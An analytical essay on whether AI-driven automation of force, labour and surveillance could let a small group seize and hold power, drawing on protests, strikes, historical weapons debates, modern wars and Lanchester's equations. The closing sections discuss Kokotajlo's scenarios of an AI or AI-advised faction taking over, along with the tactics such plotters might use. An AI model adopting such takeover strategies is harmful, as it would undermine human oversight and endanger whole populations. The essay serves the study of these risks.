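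Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that surveillance is much less useful against a general revolt. In China in November 2022, protests against the covid lockdowns broke out in several cities despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks. Iran had installed AI cameras to catch women who broke the dress code, but millions of people still took to the streets in January 2026. The government survived by shooting protesters, with help from foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000.

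Iran is difficult evidence for both sides of the argument about automated repression, because surveillance failed to prevent the uprising, but the regime found enough people to carry out a massacre without any automated force. An automated force would have mattered most if those gunmen had refused.

Anastasopoulos and Lian also argue that because real dissidents are rare, even an accurate system will mostly flag innocent people. In their example, the system is 99 percent accurate and one person in 10,000 is a genuine threat. In a country of 10 million, the system would catch 990 of the 1,000 genuine threats, but it would also flag 1 percent of everyone else, or 99,990 people. Fewer than 1 percent of the people flagged would be genuine threats, so a regime that punished them all would be using something close to indiscriminate violence.

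Their conclusion that no amount of computing power can change this seems too strong. The number of false alarms depends on the error rate, and a system that wrongly flagged one person in 10,000 would produce only about 1,000. A ruler can also treat an alarm as a reason to investigate further. If checking each of the roughly 100,000 people took two officers a day, a force of 200,000 could finish in one day. A force of 5,000 would need 40 days, which is a serious problem if new alarms arrive every week. But AI that could analyze each suspect's messages and movements might do most of the checking.

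Their other objections are harder to solve with engineering. People who know what the system looks for will leave their phones at home, wear masks or talk in code. Local officials also have reasons to corrupt the data. In Henan province in 2022, officials reportedly turned the covid health codes of bank depositors red to stop them from travelling to a protest about their frozen savings. This was effective coercion without weapons, but it also taught people that a red code might have nothing to do with their health. A ruler who relies on such data may not find out how many people hate him until they are already protesting.

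### When people stop working

A regime that can find and kill its opponents still needs food, electricity, revenue and skilled work. Strikes have therefore brought down governments that had plenty of weapons. In 1978 the shah of Iran had one of the best-equipped armies in the region, but oil workers went on strike that autumn and cut off most of his revenue. He left the country in January 1979.

Force can also break strikes, because people with families to feed usually go back to work if they think resistance is hopeless. Poland's communist government declared martial law in December 1981, interned thousands of members of the independent trade union Solidarity and ended the main strikes within about two weeks. Peter Liberman argued in *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) that ruthless occupiers have often profited from occupying modern industrial economies, as Germany did in western Europe during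 the Second World War.

People who are forced to work may not work well. An overseer can count sacks of coal, but it is much harder to tell whether a doctor, an engineer or a programmer is trying. Poland's government got its miners back to work, but the economy never became healthy, and in 1989 the government had to negotiate with the union it had banned. Better monitoring would help a ruler, especially with work done on computers. It would help less where the worker knows far more about the job than the overseer does.

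The more radical reply is that a ruler could replace the strikers with AI workers. Forethought argues that this might make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that a new ruler could eventually replace even the people who had supported the coup. It cites a rough estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to buy and run, which might fall below $1 once robots are mass-produced.

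A ruler facing a strike would only have to replace the strikers in essential jobs, not automate the whole economy. Suppose again a country of 10 million, with five million workers, and that one in ten of them does work people would miss within weeks, such as running power stations, treating water or moving food. If half of those 500,000 strike, the ruler has to replace 250,000 people, who would normally work about 500 million hours a year. Replacing those hours would cost $9 billion a year at $18 an hour, or $500 million at $1 an hour. If each robot could work 6,000 hours a year, about 83,000 would be enough.

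Many governments could afford this if the robots could do the jobs. But a robot that carries boxes across a warehouse cannot replace a crew repairing a power line in a storm, and Forethought acknowledges that robots need significant technological progress before they can match people at all tasks. The robots would also have to be in place before the strike began, since Kapp lasted only four days. If 2,000 technicians maintained them, those technicians would have the power that the 250,000 strikers had lost, and would find it much easier to organise.

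Office work is closer to being automated than physical work. Software could assess taxes, pay soldiers and answer letters, so a ruler might be able to do without the civil servants who defied Kapp well before he could do without the electricians.

Revenue could also stop depending on most people's work. Governments funded by oil need little from their citizens, and political scientists have long suspected that this makes them less accountable. Forethought expects something similar if a state can tax AI companies instead of workers. A ruler with that revenue might import food and pay foreign technicians, and would need very little automation outside the industry that earned the money. The ruler would still need the cooperation of the people who ran the data centres and their power stations, just as the shah needed his oil workers.

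No country today is therefore anywhere near automated enough to defeat a general strike, except perhaps where a small, guarded industry can pay for everything else. But no ruler would have to plan the change, because companies will replace workers whenever machines are cheaper, and each replacement will leave fewer people whose refusal to work could stop the country.

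## Did earlier weapons decide whether many or few held power?

Several writers have argued that ordinary people once gained political power because rulers needed them to fight, much as workers can bargain with a ruler because the economy needs them. On this view, weapons spread power when most people can afford and use them, and concentrate it when only a few can. If so, automation could remove both soldiers' ability to refuse an order and the bargaining power that helped ordinary people win political rights.

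### Cheap weapons and costly ones

George Orwell gave the idea its best-known form in October 1945, two months after the atomic bombings of Japan. In *You and the Atom Bomb*, he proposed that despotism tends to follow when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that the common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He expected this rule to hold generally, with some exceptions. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones. Workshops almost anywhere could make a musket, and he thought this had made the American and French revolutions possible. Rifles were harder to make but easy to smuggle, so even Moroccans and Tibetans could put up a fight for independence.

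Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state or plunged the world back into barbarism. But the bomb was as hard to make as a battleship, so he feared that two or three unconquerable super-states would divide the world and that their subjects would lose all power to revolt.

In *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, the American historian Carroll Quigley (1983) called a weapon "amateur" if an ordinary man could buy it with no more than a year's savings and learn to use it in weeks or months. "Specialist" weapons cost more and take longer to master. He put the golden age of amateur weapons at about 1880, when an American could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100 and no government had anything better. At such times, he argued, a minority cannot easily force a majority to obey, so politics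 tends towards majority rule. Medieval knights were at the other extreme. Each one needed more than a hundred peasants to support him, and the peasants had almost no political power.

The American South fits Quigley's argument poorly, at almost exactly the time he chose. Black people were a majority in Mississippi and South Carolina, and many of them had guns. Yet in 1875 and 1876, armed white groups used murder and intimidation to drive the party that Black voters supported out of office. Both sides could buy the same rifles, but the white groups had experienced Confederate officers and little fear of prosecution.

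In 1961 Quigley hoped for new weapons so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas armed with them could revive democracy, according to a passage the Independent Institute (1983) quotes. A single small drone would meet his test for an amateur weapon, but a fleet of 10,000 would not.

Quigley also distinguished weapons that kill from weapons that compel. A policeman can use a baton for anything from a tap to a knockout blow, and so can force a man into a vehicle, whereas someone with a gun can only shoot the man or threaten to. The distinction is too sharp, since most people will get into the vehicle at gunpoint, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian robots. But it helps explain why a ruler with plenty of armed drones would still want police.

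### How many people have to fight

The sociologist Stanislav Andreski focused more on how many people had to use weapons than on what the weapons cost. His *Military Organization and Society* (1954) introduced the military participation ratio, roughly the share of a population that serves in the armed forces. When the ratio is high, rulers depend on many people's willingness to fight and have to treat them better, so inequality tends to fall. When a few warriors are enough, they can live off everyone else. Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005) quotes his view that military organisation shapes society mainly through "the distribution of naked power", meaning the ability to use violence.

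Andreski also thought it mattered how easily troops could overpower civilians. By 1954 he believed that organised forces had gained such an advantage over unarmed people that a single world power could keep down the whole planet's population fairly easily. He doubted that even the United States would remain liberal in that position.

The economics writer Noah Smith applied similar reasoning to drones in *Drones will cause an upheaval of society* (2014). In his account, noblemen who had trained all their lives ruled the battlefield in 1400, until guns let a farmer with two weeks' training shoot one off his horse. After that, rulers had to motivate large numbers of ordinary people instead of winning over a few warriors. Smith called this "People Power" and expected it to end once robot armies became cheaper than infantry. Then, he wrote, "the few will be able to do whatever they want to the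 many", and no change in public opinion would threaten them.

The economic part of the argument is that as a country gets richer, its soldiers' wages rise and people value soldiers' lives more, while machines tend to get cheaper. In November 2025, Smith argued in *The future of war is the future of society*, an essay on his blog Noahpinion, that the war in Ukraine had vindicated him. His forecast about the battlefield has held up well, but the war is much weaker evidence for his forecast about politics, because Russia and Ukraine both still need hundreds of thousands of soldiers.

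### What made armies so large

Guns may have had less to do with mass armies than Smith suggests. Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012), in *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, collected figures on the armed forces of 13 great powers between 1600 and 2000. Their main analysis covers 443 country-years of war.

| Century | Average size of wartime forces | Average share of the population serving |
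|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8 percent |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6 percent |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7 percent |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4 percent |

Armies grew in every century, but the share of the population that served in them barely changed for 300 years. If guns had given ordinary people power by making rulers need more of them as soldiers, that share should have risen long before 1900.

Onorato and colleagues think the main obstacle to larger armies was food. Soldiers could march to a battle, but somebody had to carry their supplies or they had to live off the land. Napoleon's armies moved quickly partly because they would have starved if they had stayed put. Railways could carry food and ammunition as well as men, and the telegraph let generals command far more soldiers.

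To test this, the researchers looked for abrupt changes in the data after particular dates. From 1859, when France made the first major military use of railways, wartime forces were on average about two million larger than before, and the share of the population serving was 2.1 percentage points higher. After 1970, as precise long-range missiles became practical, the average force shrank by about 1.2 million and the share serving fell by two percentage points. There was no reliable jump after 1789, although many scholars trace the mass army to the French Revolution. HistoryNet describes the revolutionaries' call-up of 1793 as incomplete and temporary, but credits them with the idea that later made mass armies possible.

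A more direct test used the length of each country's railways. Every extra thousand kilometres of track was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or 32,000 to 35,000 after adjusting for factors such as population and income. Governments that expected a war might have built more railways, but the researchers cite evidence that such governments usually took over existing lines instead. They cite no similar evidence for missiles. Leaving out both world wars also changes the results considerably, so the pattern depends heavily on two very unusual events.

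An automated force would fall well outside this record. A ruler who held a country of 10 million with 5,000 loyalists would need 0.05 percent of the population, about a quarter of the lowest wartime share in the data. Even medieval Europe needed nearly 1 percent, on Quigley's figure of about a hundred peasants for each knight.

### Whether soldiers got the vote

If fighting earns people political rights, the vote should follow mass military service. The table shows when seven of the great powers made conscription universal, according to Onorato and colleagues, and when nearly all men in each country gained the vote in national elections.

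| Country | Universal conscription | Vote for nearly all men |
|---|---|---|
| Prussia, later Germany | 1813 | 1867 |
| Austria | 1868 | 1907 |
| Japan | 1873 | 1925 |
| Russia | 1874 | 1917 |
| France | 1905 | 1848 |
| Italy | 1907 | 1912 |
| Britain | 1916 | 1918 |

Britain best fits the idea that mass military service widened the vote. About four in ten men could not vote before the First World War, and politicians found it hard to refuse them once so many had fought. Italy's law of 1912 gave the vote to men who had done military service but were otherwise too young and uneducated to qualify. In France, however, the vote came before mass military service, and in Germany, Austria and Japan it came between 39 and 54 years after, long enough that many other changes could explain it.

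Russia's conscripts won the vote only by mutiny. In 1917 the soldiers stationed in Petrograd refused to keep shooting at crowds and joined them, and the tsar fell. The Bolsheviks seized power that autumn, dissolved the elected assembly within months, and then conscripted millions of men into the Red Army to defend a one-party state.

The statistical evidence is similarly ambiguous. Onorato and colleagues found that democracies at war mobilised about 1.3 or 1.4 percentage points more of their population than other states did, though their armies were not reliably larger. They think this is because people with rights are more willing to fight. If so, rights come before mobilisation, the reverse of the order Andreski's argument requires.

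There is better evidence that mass war made the rich pay more tax. The top rate of American income tax rose from 15 percent in 1916 to 77 percent in 1918. The historian Walter Scheidel argued in *The Great Leveler* (2017) that only mass mobilisation for war, revolution, state collapse and plague have ever greatly reduced inequality. He told the New Statesman (2017) that democracy, trade unions and social legislation also played a part by interacting with these shocks. LSE's *Book Review* (2018) objects that his thesis leaves little room for peaceful reforms. One of Scheidel's examples is Sweden, where wartime taxes helped make the welfare state possible. Sweden mobilised in the Second World War but did not fight, which suggests that a government's need for soldiers can matter even without the destruction of war.

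Governments could also reward military service without giving people power. Alesina, Reich and Riboni, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Nation-building, nationalism, and wars* (2017), argue that when states replaced mercenaries with conscripts, rulers provided more public goods and took less for themselves. But they also tried to make their people more alike through nation-building, and a conscript taught at school to love his country may ask for less in return for defending it.

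Some groups gained very little from military service. Levy calls a group's ability to turn service into rights and other rewards "convertibility", and argues that it varies widely. More than a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, yet most of those in the South could not vote until 1965.

Mass armies have also served dictators well. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compared the number of full-time soldiers per thousand people in Marxist and other states, and argued that a regime's structure determines the size of its army. Smith concedes that Stalin and Mao used People Power to build tyrannies, but replies that they still had to win popular support, and that their regimes softened once people had "wised up". This seems too generous, since both men ruled for about a quarter of a century and died in office, and it was party leaders who relaxed the system afterwards. A conscript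 carries a rifle under orders and hands it back when he leaves, so an army of millions gives its members power over the government only if they can act together against their officers.

### Muskets under kings and shoguns

Writers who agree that weapons decided whether many or few held power disagree about the musket, which ought to be the clearest case. Orwell called it democratic, and Smith dates the liberation of the common man from the arrival of the gun. Quigley thought that guns remained expensive and hard to use for more than 400 years and did little for ordinary people until the late 18th century. A table from the foreword to his book, which Isegoria reproduces, pairs the muskets, pikes and artillery of 1520 to 1800 with dynastic monarchy. If the same gun can count as democratic or authoritarian, writers may be choosing the label after seeing who was in power.

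Gunpowder strengthened many kings. Cannon could knock down the castles of rebellious nobles, and few nobles could afford as many cannon as the king. France's national assembly, the Estates-General, did not meet between 1614 and 1789, and in that time French kings built the largest army in western Europe. In England, Parliament defeated the king in the 1640s and by the 1690s controlled both his taxes and his right to keep an army in peacetime. The weapon cannot explain this difference, because English and French soldiers carried similar muskets.

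Taxation better explains whether many or few held power. English kings could not pay for a long war without Parliament, but French kings could collect some taxes without calling the Estates-General. An assembly did not necessarily weaken a state. Onorato and colleagues found some evidence that states whose assemblies controlled taxes and spending fielded larger forces, perhaps because people pay and lend more willingly when they have some say over the money.

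By the late 16th century, Japanese warlords had given firearms to thousands of peasant foot soldiers, much as in Smith's story. In 1588 Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who had almost finished unifying the country, ordered peasants to hand over their swords, spears and guns. The samurai, a hereditary warrior class, stayed in power until the 1860s. Peasants had shown that they could use the new weapon, but they had no organisation that could stop the government from confiscating it.

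The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Thinking about Military History in an Age of Drones, Hackers, and IEDs* notes that gunpowder also made widespread slavery and the destruction of native populations possible outside Europe. A weapon that gave European commoners more power at home could therefore take power from the people they conquered.

### The stirrup and the longbow

In 1962 the American historian Lynn White made the most famous claim that a device created a social order. He argued that stirrups reached the Franks in the early eighth century and let a rider strike with the full weight of his horse behind the lance. Horses and armour were expensive, so the Frankish ruler Charles Martel took land from the Church and gave it to men who would fight for him on horseback. White thought feudalism grew out of these grants.

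Many historians now reject this account. Archaeologists have found few stirrups in Frankish graves of the period, and pictures suggest that riders adopted the new way of holding a lance only centuries later. Frankish rulers were also granting land to followers before Martel. Other peoples had stirrups without developing anything like feudalism. The Anglo-Saxons had them by the tenth century and still usually got off their horses to fight. Quigley thought weapons shaped politics, but he treated the stirrup as a detail in a much older tradition of fighting on horseback.

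The longbow more plausibly changed battles, but Orwell's description of it as democratic is doubtful. At Agincourt in 1415, an English army of mostly archers beat a larger French army that included many armoured noblemen. The French had to advance through deep mud between woods, towards archers behind sharpened stakes. The same bows might have been much less effective on open, dry ground.

A longbow was cheap, but it took years of practice to shoot one well, so it would not count as an amateur weapon by Quigley's test. English kings wanted trained archers, so in 1363 Edward III ordered men to practise on holidays. The archers fought for wages in a war over their king's claim to the French throne, but their service did not win them the vote. In 1381 English rebels, many of them with bows, entered London and killed the archbishop of Canterbury. King Richard II promised to end serfdom, waited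 for the crowds to go home, then withdrew the promise and had the leaders executed.

### After the mass army

The decades since 1970 are a fairly good test of the thesis, because the great powers' armies shrank while their best weapons became more expensive. Portugal, Spain, South Korea, Taiwan and most of Latin America and eastern Europe became democracies between 1974 and 2000. Under Orwell's rule or Quigley's, democracy should have retreated, and Quigley's table, which classes the whole period from 1934 as authoritarian, does not fit this record. Britain had given up conscription by 1960 and the United States did so in 1973, and both continued to hold elections.

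One possible reason is that governments still needed people's money. The political scientist Jonathan Caverley told Holland (2014), in *Does Rising Inequality Make a Democracy More Warlike?*, that modern war had become "an exercise in check-writing rather than social mobilization". Governments then bargain with taxpayers instead of soldiers, which may be worse for the poor. Peltier (2025) reviewed research on military spending and concluded that most of it links higher spending to wider inequality, which may weaken democracy. But this decline would be slow, unlike the sudden loss of power that Orwell feared.

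It is also harder to take rights away than to withhold them, so democracy could outlast the mass army that helped to create it. To take an invented example, suppose a government needs a million soldiers, and men without the vote will serve only for an extra $5,000 a year each, or $5 billion. If giving them the vote would cost the ruling class $3 billion a year in higher taxes, the vote is the cheaper way to get an army. If better weapons then reduce the army to 200,000, the extra pay would cost only $1 billion, and a government that had never extended the vote would have no reason to do so. A government that had already extended it could save $2 billion a year by abolishing it, but not if the resulting strikes, unpaid taxes and unrest would cost more than that.

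The soldiers who remained could also still hold back, as the forces in Leipzig did in 1989. With an automated force, rulers could have to offer soldiers almost nothing for their consent. If that force could also break strikes and collect taxes, it would make existing rights easier to abolish.

Smith's later essay puts much more weight on organisation than his first. Steppe armies had most of the same kinds of bows and riding equipment as the Mongols about a thousand years before Genghis Khan, but only his reforms held them together well enough to conquer China. Europeans had cannon and muskets for at least a century before they fielded armies of hundreds of thousands, which required better tax collection and larger loans. The states that collected taxes best tended to win. Weapons changed how many people a ruler had to satisfy, but taxation, organisation and law did at least as much to decide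 who ruled.

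## What does the replacement of older aircraft by newer ones and by drones show?

An air force with modern aircraft can usually destroy one whose aircraft and radars are a few decades older, while losing very little. Some writers on AI think a small group could gain a similar lead over every other force, and defeat a whole army, if it controlled AI that did decades of weapons research in a year or two.

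Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, has argued that a faction whose AI developed the weapons of about 2040 early might gain a large enough advantage to take over the world. The weapons he expected to matter by then included swarms of small drones, rifles that choose when to fire, and command software that finds the enemy first. He called the gap between these weapons and those of about 2020 "small" because human engineers would close it in 20 years anyway. He also expected the faction to keep control of what it took, because cameras would track everything that moved. Kokotajlo acknowledged that he had no official expertise, and he thought AI was much more likely to take over through persuasion and politics than through war.

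Even with designs 20 years ahead of everyone else's, the group would need time to turn them into weapons. The United States chose the design of the F-35 fighter in 2001, and the first squadron was ready for combat in 2015. AI could shorten the engineering a great deal, but the group would still need factories, explosives, and test flights to find errors in the simulations. If it did field weapons that far ahead, past wars give some idea of how large an army it could beat.

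### The Gulf War

In January 1991 a coalition led by the United States attacked Iraq, which had invaded Kuwait the previous August. According to *Operation Desert Storm* (1996), a study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, the air campaign lasted 43 days and used about 1,600 American combat aircraft. They flew about 40,000 attack missions and 50,000 support missions. The U.S. Air Force (1991) estimated that the coalition had destroyed over 400 Iraqi aircraft, counting 122 that fled to Iran, without losing any of its own in air-to-air combat. Investigators later concluded that an Iraqi fighter had probably shot down a US Navy jet on the first night.

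The 1991 Gulf War is the best case for the analogy, but the gap between the two sides' fighters was smaller than people tend to assume. Iraq's best fighter, the Soviet MiG-29, entered service in the early 1980s. The American F-15, which shot several of them down, entered service in 1976. The F-15 pilots had much better training, and radar aircraft told them where the Iraqis were. The coalition did have some weapons that were a generation ahead, above all the F-117 stealth bomber. But GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found that manufacturers and the Pentagon had made many claims about the F-117 and guided weapons that were overstated, misleading or impossible to verify.

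The ground war was just as one-sided. *Victory Misunderstood* (Biddle, 1996) reports that 795,000 coalition troops destroyed an army of hundreds of thousands and lost 240 people, fewer than one in 3,000. In a sandstorm on 26 February, an American unit of nine tanks and 12 lighter armoured vehicles ran into the main position of an Iraqi Republican Guard brigade. In about 40 minutes it hit 37 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles. Experts had tried hard to predict the coalition's losses before the war, but most of their published estimates were more than ten times too high. Their errors are a reason to doubt any confident claim that a technological lead could not produce a rout.

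Stephen Biddle, an American political scientist, doubts that technology alone explains it. About 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the bombing, too many for bombing to have won the war before the ground attack. At least 600 of them belonged to divisions that fought back, while the German army in Normandy had fewer than 500 tanks in July 1944. The US Marines suffered fewer losses than the Army, although most of their tanks were a 1960s model without thermal sights or modern armour. If the newest American tanks had made the difference, the Marines should have suffered more. The Iraqi conscripts at the border gave up, but the Guard fired on the Americans at close range and counterattacked after dark.

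Biddle attributes the low coalition losses to new weapons and Iraqi mistakes, which multiplied each other's effects. The Guard had parked its tanks behind mounds of loose sand, which revealed their positions and could not stop a shell. Its outposts gave little warning of the attack. Against an army that made such mistakes, American weapons worked about as well as they had on the test range. Biddle thinks coalition losses would probably have reached or passed the pre-war estimates if the Iraqis had not made them. The mistakes would also have been less deadly against older weapons, since many earlier armies had fought as badly as Iraq's without losing so lopsidedly.

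The Marines' success with old tanks also counts slightly against this theory, although they had the coalition's air force overhead and it had bombed their opponents for six weeks. Biddle later generalized the argument in his book *Military Power*. As the Ashbrook Center's *Transformation* explains, the book argues that "force employment", meaning how an army uses its troops and weapons, matters more than how many it has or how advanced the weapons are.

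How reassuring Biddle's argument should be depends on who would face the new weapons. Officers defending a capital against a surprise attack by unfamiliar machines might well blunder as badly as the Guard did. But a small group couldn't count on that, and if the defenders avoided such mistakes, it would have far less to fall back on than the coalition, which had 795,000 people as well as better weapons.

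A ruler doesn't need a 20-year technological lead to defeat lightly armed civilians. Iraq's army had just lost to the Americans when, in March 1991, rebels seized most of the cities in the Shia south and the Kurdish north. Saddam Hussein's surviving troops retook the cities within weeks, using tanks and helicopters that had been useless against the Americans, and killed tens of thousands of people.

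### Nagorno-Karabakh

In the autumn of 2020, Azerbaijan fought Armenian forces for 44 days over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenians had held since the 1990s. Azerbaijan had Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones, which carry small guided missiles, and Israeli drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The Armenians relied mainly on Soviet air defences, many of them designed to hit fast jets. Azerbaijan also turned some An-2 biplanes, a design from the 1940s, into uncrewed decoys. When the Armenians fired at the biplanes, they gave away their positions to the modern drones.

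Analysts who counted wrecks in photographs and video found that the Armenian side had lost more than 200 tanks, several times as many as Azerbaijan's newer force. But the death tolls were much closer than in the Gulf War, with about 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers killed and roughly 3,800 on the Armenian side. The drones could destroy tanks and guns, but infantry had to take the ground. In the decisive battle, for the hilltop town of Shusha, Azerbaijani soldiers climbed through forests and ravines and took the town at close quarters, partly in fog that obscured the drones' view. Azerbaijan was also the larger country and spent about three times as much on its armed forces.

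Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, quotes the researcher Jack Watling, who says the war did not solve how to get enough troops to an objective or how to keep them there without steady losses to whatever can now find and hit them. An attacker needs many soldiers to hold a place, but drones find soldiers most easily when they are gathered together. A ruler facing an unarmed crowd would not have this problem unless part of the army sided with the crowd.

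Azerbaijan took the rest of the region in a single day in September 2023, after blockading it for months. More than 100,000 Armenians, nearly the whole population, left within about a week. Better weapons helped Azerbaijan win the territory, but it never had to make those people work, pay taxes or obey.

### The simpler weapon

The TB2, which costs several million dollars, became briefly famous in Ukraine too, at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Once Russia had organised its air defences, the drone could rarely survive near the front, and Ukraine used it much less for attacks. The larger American MQ-9 Reaper, which costs about $30 million, has also been vulnerable. In the spring of 2025, the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, shot down seven in about six weeks.

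In Ukraine, small drones took over much of the work even though they were slower, less powerful and shorter-ranged than the aircraft they replaced. Wirtz (2025), in *Colin Gray, the RMA, and the Rise of Drone Warfare*, cites an estimate that ten small drones at $500 each can immobilise a $10 million Russian tank. If that is typical, a tank costs 2,000 times as much as the drones needed to stop it. Davis reckons that the price of one Javelin, the best-known American anti-tank missile, would buy more than 130 small attack drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeded, that would mean 13 successful strikes for the price of one missile, at over four times the range. One Ukrainian company makes more than 30,000 drones a month, while the United States makes about 50,000 standard artillery shells a month.

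These ratios make the drones look slightly better than they are, because they leave out the operators and support staff. Wirtz also notes reports from the front that drones work better alongside artillery, which keeps infantry under cover and disrupts jamming and air defences. He can imagine a well-equipped army with good countermeasures driving through a drone force before the drones could do much harm.

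Still, the shift to cheap drones counts against the idea that weapons advance along a single path, with the leader a certain number of years ahead. Nobody would have called a hobbyist's quadcopter carrying a grenade 20 years ahead of a Reaper. It solved the problem differently, and it won because an army could afford to lose it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) goes further and argues that shortage pushes armies towards choices that make their weapons deadlier, while the way rich Western militaries buy weapons does not. A group with superb AI might also decide to build cheap drones, but its strength would then depend on making huge numbers of them, which a country with more factories can do too.

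A technological lead also tends to fade. After 1991 many strategists announced a "revolution in military affairs" (RMA), in which precise weapons and better information would make older armies obsolete. Wirtz revisits the doubts that the strategist Colin Gray raised about it in 1996. Gray expected opponents to adapt, since what worked yesterday may fail tomorrow "precisely because it worked yesterday". He also expected the technology to spread quickly because so much of it came from commercial firms. Thirty years later Gray looks mostly right. According to Scharre (2026), the United States no longer has an advantage in drones and AI like the one it had in stealth and guided weapons. A plotter might not care that a lead fades, because six months is long enough for a coup, which can be over in a day, though it isn't long enough for governing.

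### Three hundred jets against 950

A report on AI and future warfare from the research institute RAND (Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues, 2026) examines how much quality can make up for numbers. In one of its examples, as described in ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, 950 cheaper autonomous fighters defeat 300 superb ones, even though each superb fighter is nine times as good as a cheaper one.

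The result comes from Lanchester's square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Suppose side A has *A* aircraft, each of which destroys enemies at a rate *a*, and side B has *B* aircraft with a rate *b*. Then

d*B*/d*t* = −*aA* and d*A*/d*t* = −*bB*.

Multiplying the first equation by *bB* and the second by *aA* makes the right-hand sides identical, so *aA*² − *bB*² stays constant throughout the battle. Whichever side starts with the larger value of quality times number squared will still have aircraft when the other has none. The number is squared because a larger force has more guns and also gives each enemy gun more targets to destroy. A University of Oxford talk on air combat calls the implications of the constant *aA*² − *bB*² counterintuitive.

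The calculation gives 9 × 300², or 810,000, for the superb fighters and 1 × 950², or 902,500, for the cheap ones. The cheap force wins with about 304 aircraft left, the square root of the difference.

The 950 cheap aircraft win only narrowly. Three times the number is enough to match nine times the quality, so 900 of them would fight the 300 better aircraft to a draw. If ground defences shot down 51 of the cheap aircraft on the way, the other side would win.

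ScienceBlog says that each superb jet kills nine enemies for every one it loses, but in these equations that holds only when the two sides have equal numbers. At 950 against 300, the cheap side loses about 2.8 aircraft at first for each one it destroys, and a little over two on average over the whole battle. If the superb jets really did keep killing nine for one, they would destroy all 950 and lose only about 106. That is the linear law, which Lanchester thought fitted fights where extra numbers can't all join in at once, as in hand-to-hand combat. Which law applies matters enormously for a small group with better weapons:

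| How many times better each superb aircraft is | Cheap aircraft needed to match 300, square law | Cheap aircraft needed to match 300, linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 600 | 1,200 |
| 9 | 900 | 2,700 |
| 27 | about 1,560 | 8,100 |
| 100 | 3,000 | 30,000 |

The figure of nine is the RAND team's estimate of how many times deadlier Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was than the American propeller-driven Mustang in 1945. The team suggests this is about as large an advantage as anyone can get over a sophisticated opponent. The Strategist's *Geek of the week* describes an earlier RAND analysis in which the gap was 27 to one and the more numerous side still won. Under the square law, the American unit in the sandstorm, with 21 vehicles against at least 69, would have needed an advantage of about 11 to one just to draw, and it did far better than a draw. But Iraq was not a sophisticated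 opponent, and the Guard's crews could barely shoot back because they couldn't see the American vehicles.

RAND estimates that a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter roughly like the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. At that price, 950 robots cost as much as about 202 J-20s, so the winning force is a third cheaper than the losing force of 300. Under the linear law, the cheaper side would need 2,700 aircraft, which would cost almost twice as much as the 300. The real price gap could be smaller, because the 300 aircraft in the example are also autonomous and would not need cockpits or trained pilots.

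The equations leave out nearly everything a clever attacker would try to exploit. They assume that every aircraft can find and shoot at any enemy, that it moves to a new target as soon as it destroys one, and that none retreats, hides, runs out of missiles or arrives late. Records of real air campaigns don't follow the square law but do show a difference between attacking and defending, and an outnumbered defender often does better by spreading out.

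Davis also points out that Lanchester had in mind a steady stream of bullets and shells. Attack drones and missiles arrive in salvos, and a defence either stops each one or doesn't. For this case the American naval officer Wayne Hughes devised different equations, which subtract the weapons the defenders can intercept from the weapons that would have hit. For example, if ten ships can each stop four missiles and each sink after two hits, a salvo of 40 accurate missiles does no damage. A salvo of 60 gets 20 through and could sink all ten. So a weaker force that strikes first, with more missiles or drones than the defence can stop, can destroy a stronger one before it replies.

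That is much better for plotters than the square law, under which a group facing an army 100 times as large would need weapons 10,000 times as good. Under either set of equations, a slow war of attrition would favour the side with more factories, so the plotters' best chance would be to hit a few headquarters, airfields and barracks before anyone realised an attack had begun.

### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

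Kokotajlo makes another argument, which relies much less on weapons, in AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*. The paper describes three early 16th-century campaigns. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannon. Two years later he had destroyed the Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the still larger Inca empire in 1532 with 168 soldiers, ambushed its emperor and took him hostage. Afonso de Albuquerque, usually with a thousand or so Portuguese, captured ports around the Indian Ocean from states that had gunpowder and sometimes more cannon than he did.

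None of them had an overwhelming technical advantage. Kokotajlo thinks they won because their weapons were somewhat better and they had more practice at this sort of strategy and diplomacy. He concludes that an AI, or people with AI advisers, might take over much of the world with an equally modest lead.

The first stage of both American conquests looked more like a coup than a war. Cortés seized the emperor Moctezuma in his own palace and gave orders through him for months. Pizarro did the same with Atahualpa, whose large army was camped nearby but held back, perhaps for fear of what would happen to him. In both empires, soldiers who could easily have crushed the newcomers waited for orders from a captive ruler. This fits Singh's findings on modern coups and lends some support to the idea that a small force can take a government by surprise.

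The later stages needed many people. For the final assault on the Aztec capital, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so Spaniards made up about 1 percent of the army or less. Most of the others came from cities such as Tlaxcala that hated Aztec rule and had their own reasons to fight. Pizarro had Inca generals on his side and then ruled for a time through an Inca puppet. Kokotajlo acknowledges that allies were crucial. The cases therefore show that a small group with a lead can end up at the head of a large coalition, but not that it can do without one. A ruler who needs 80,000 willing allies still depends on the cooperation of many people, as earlier rulers did.

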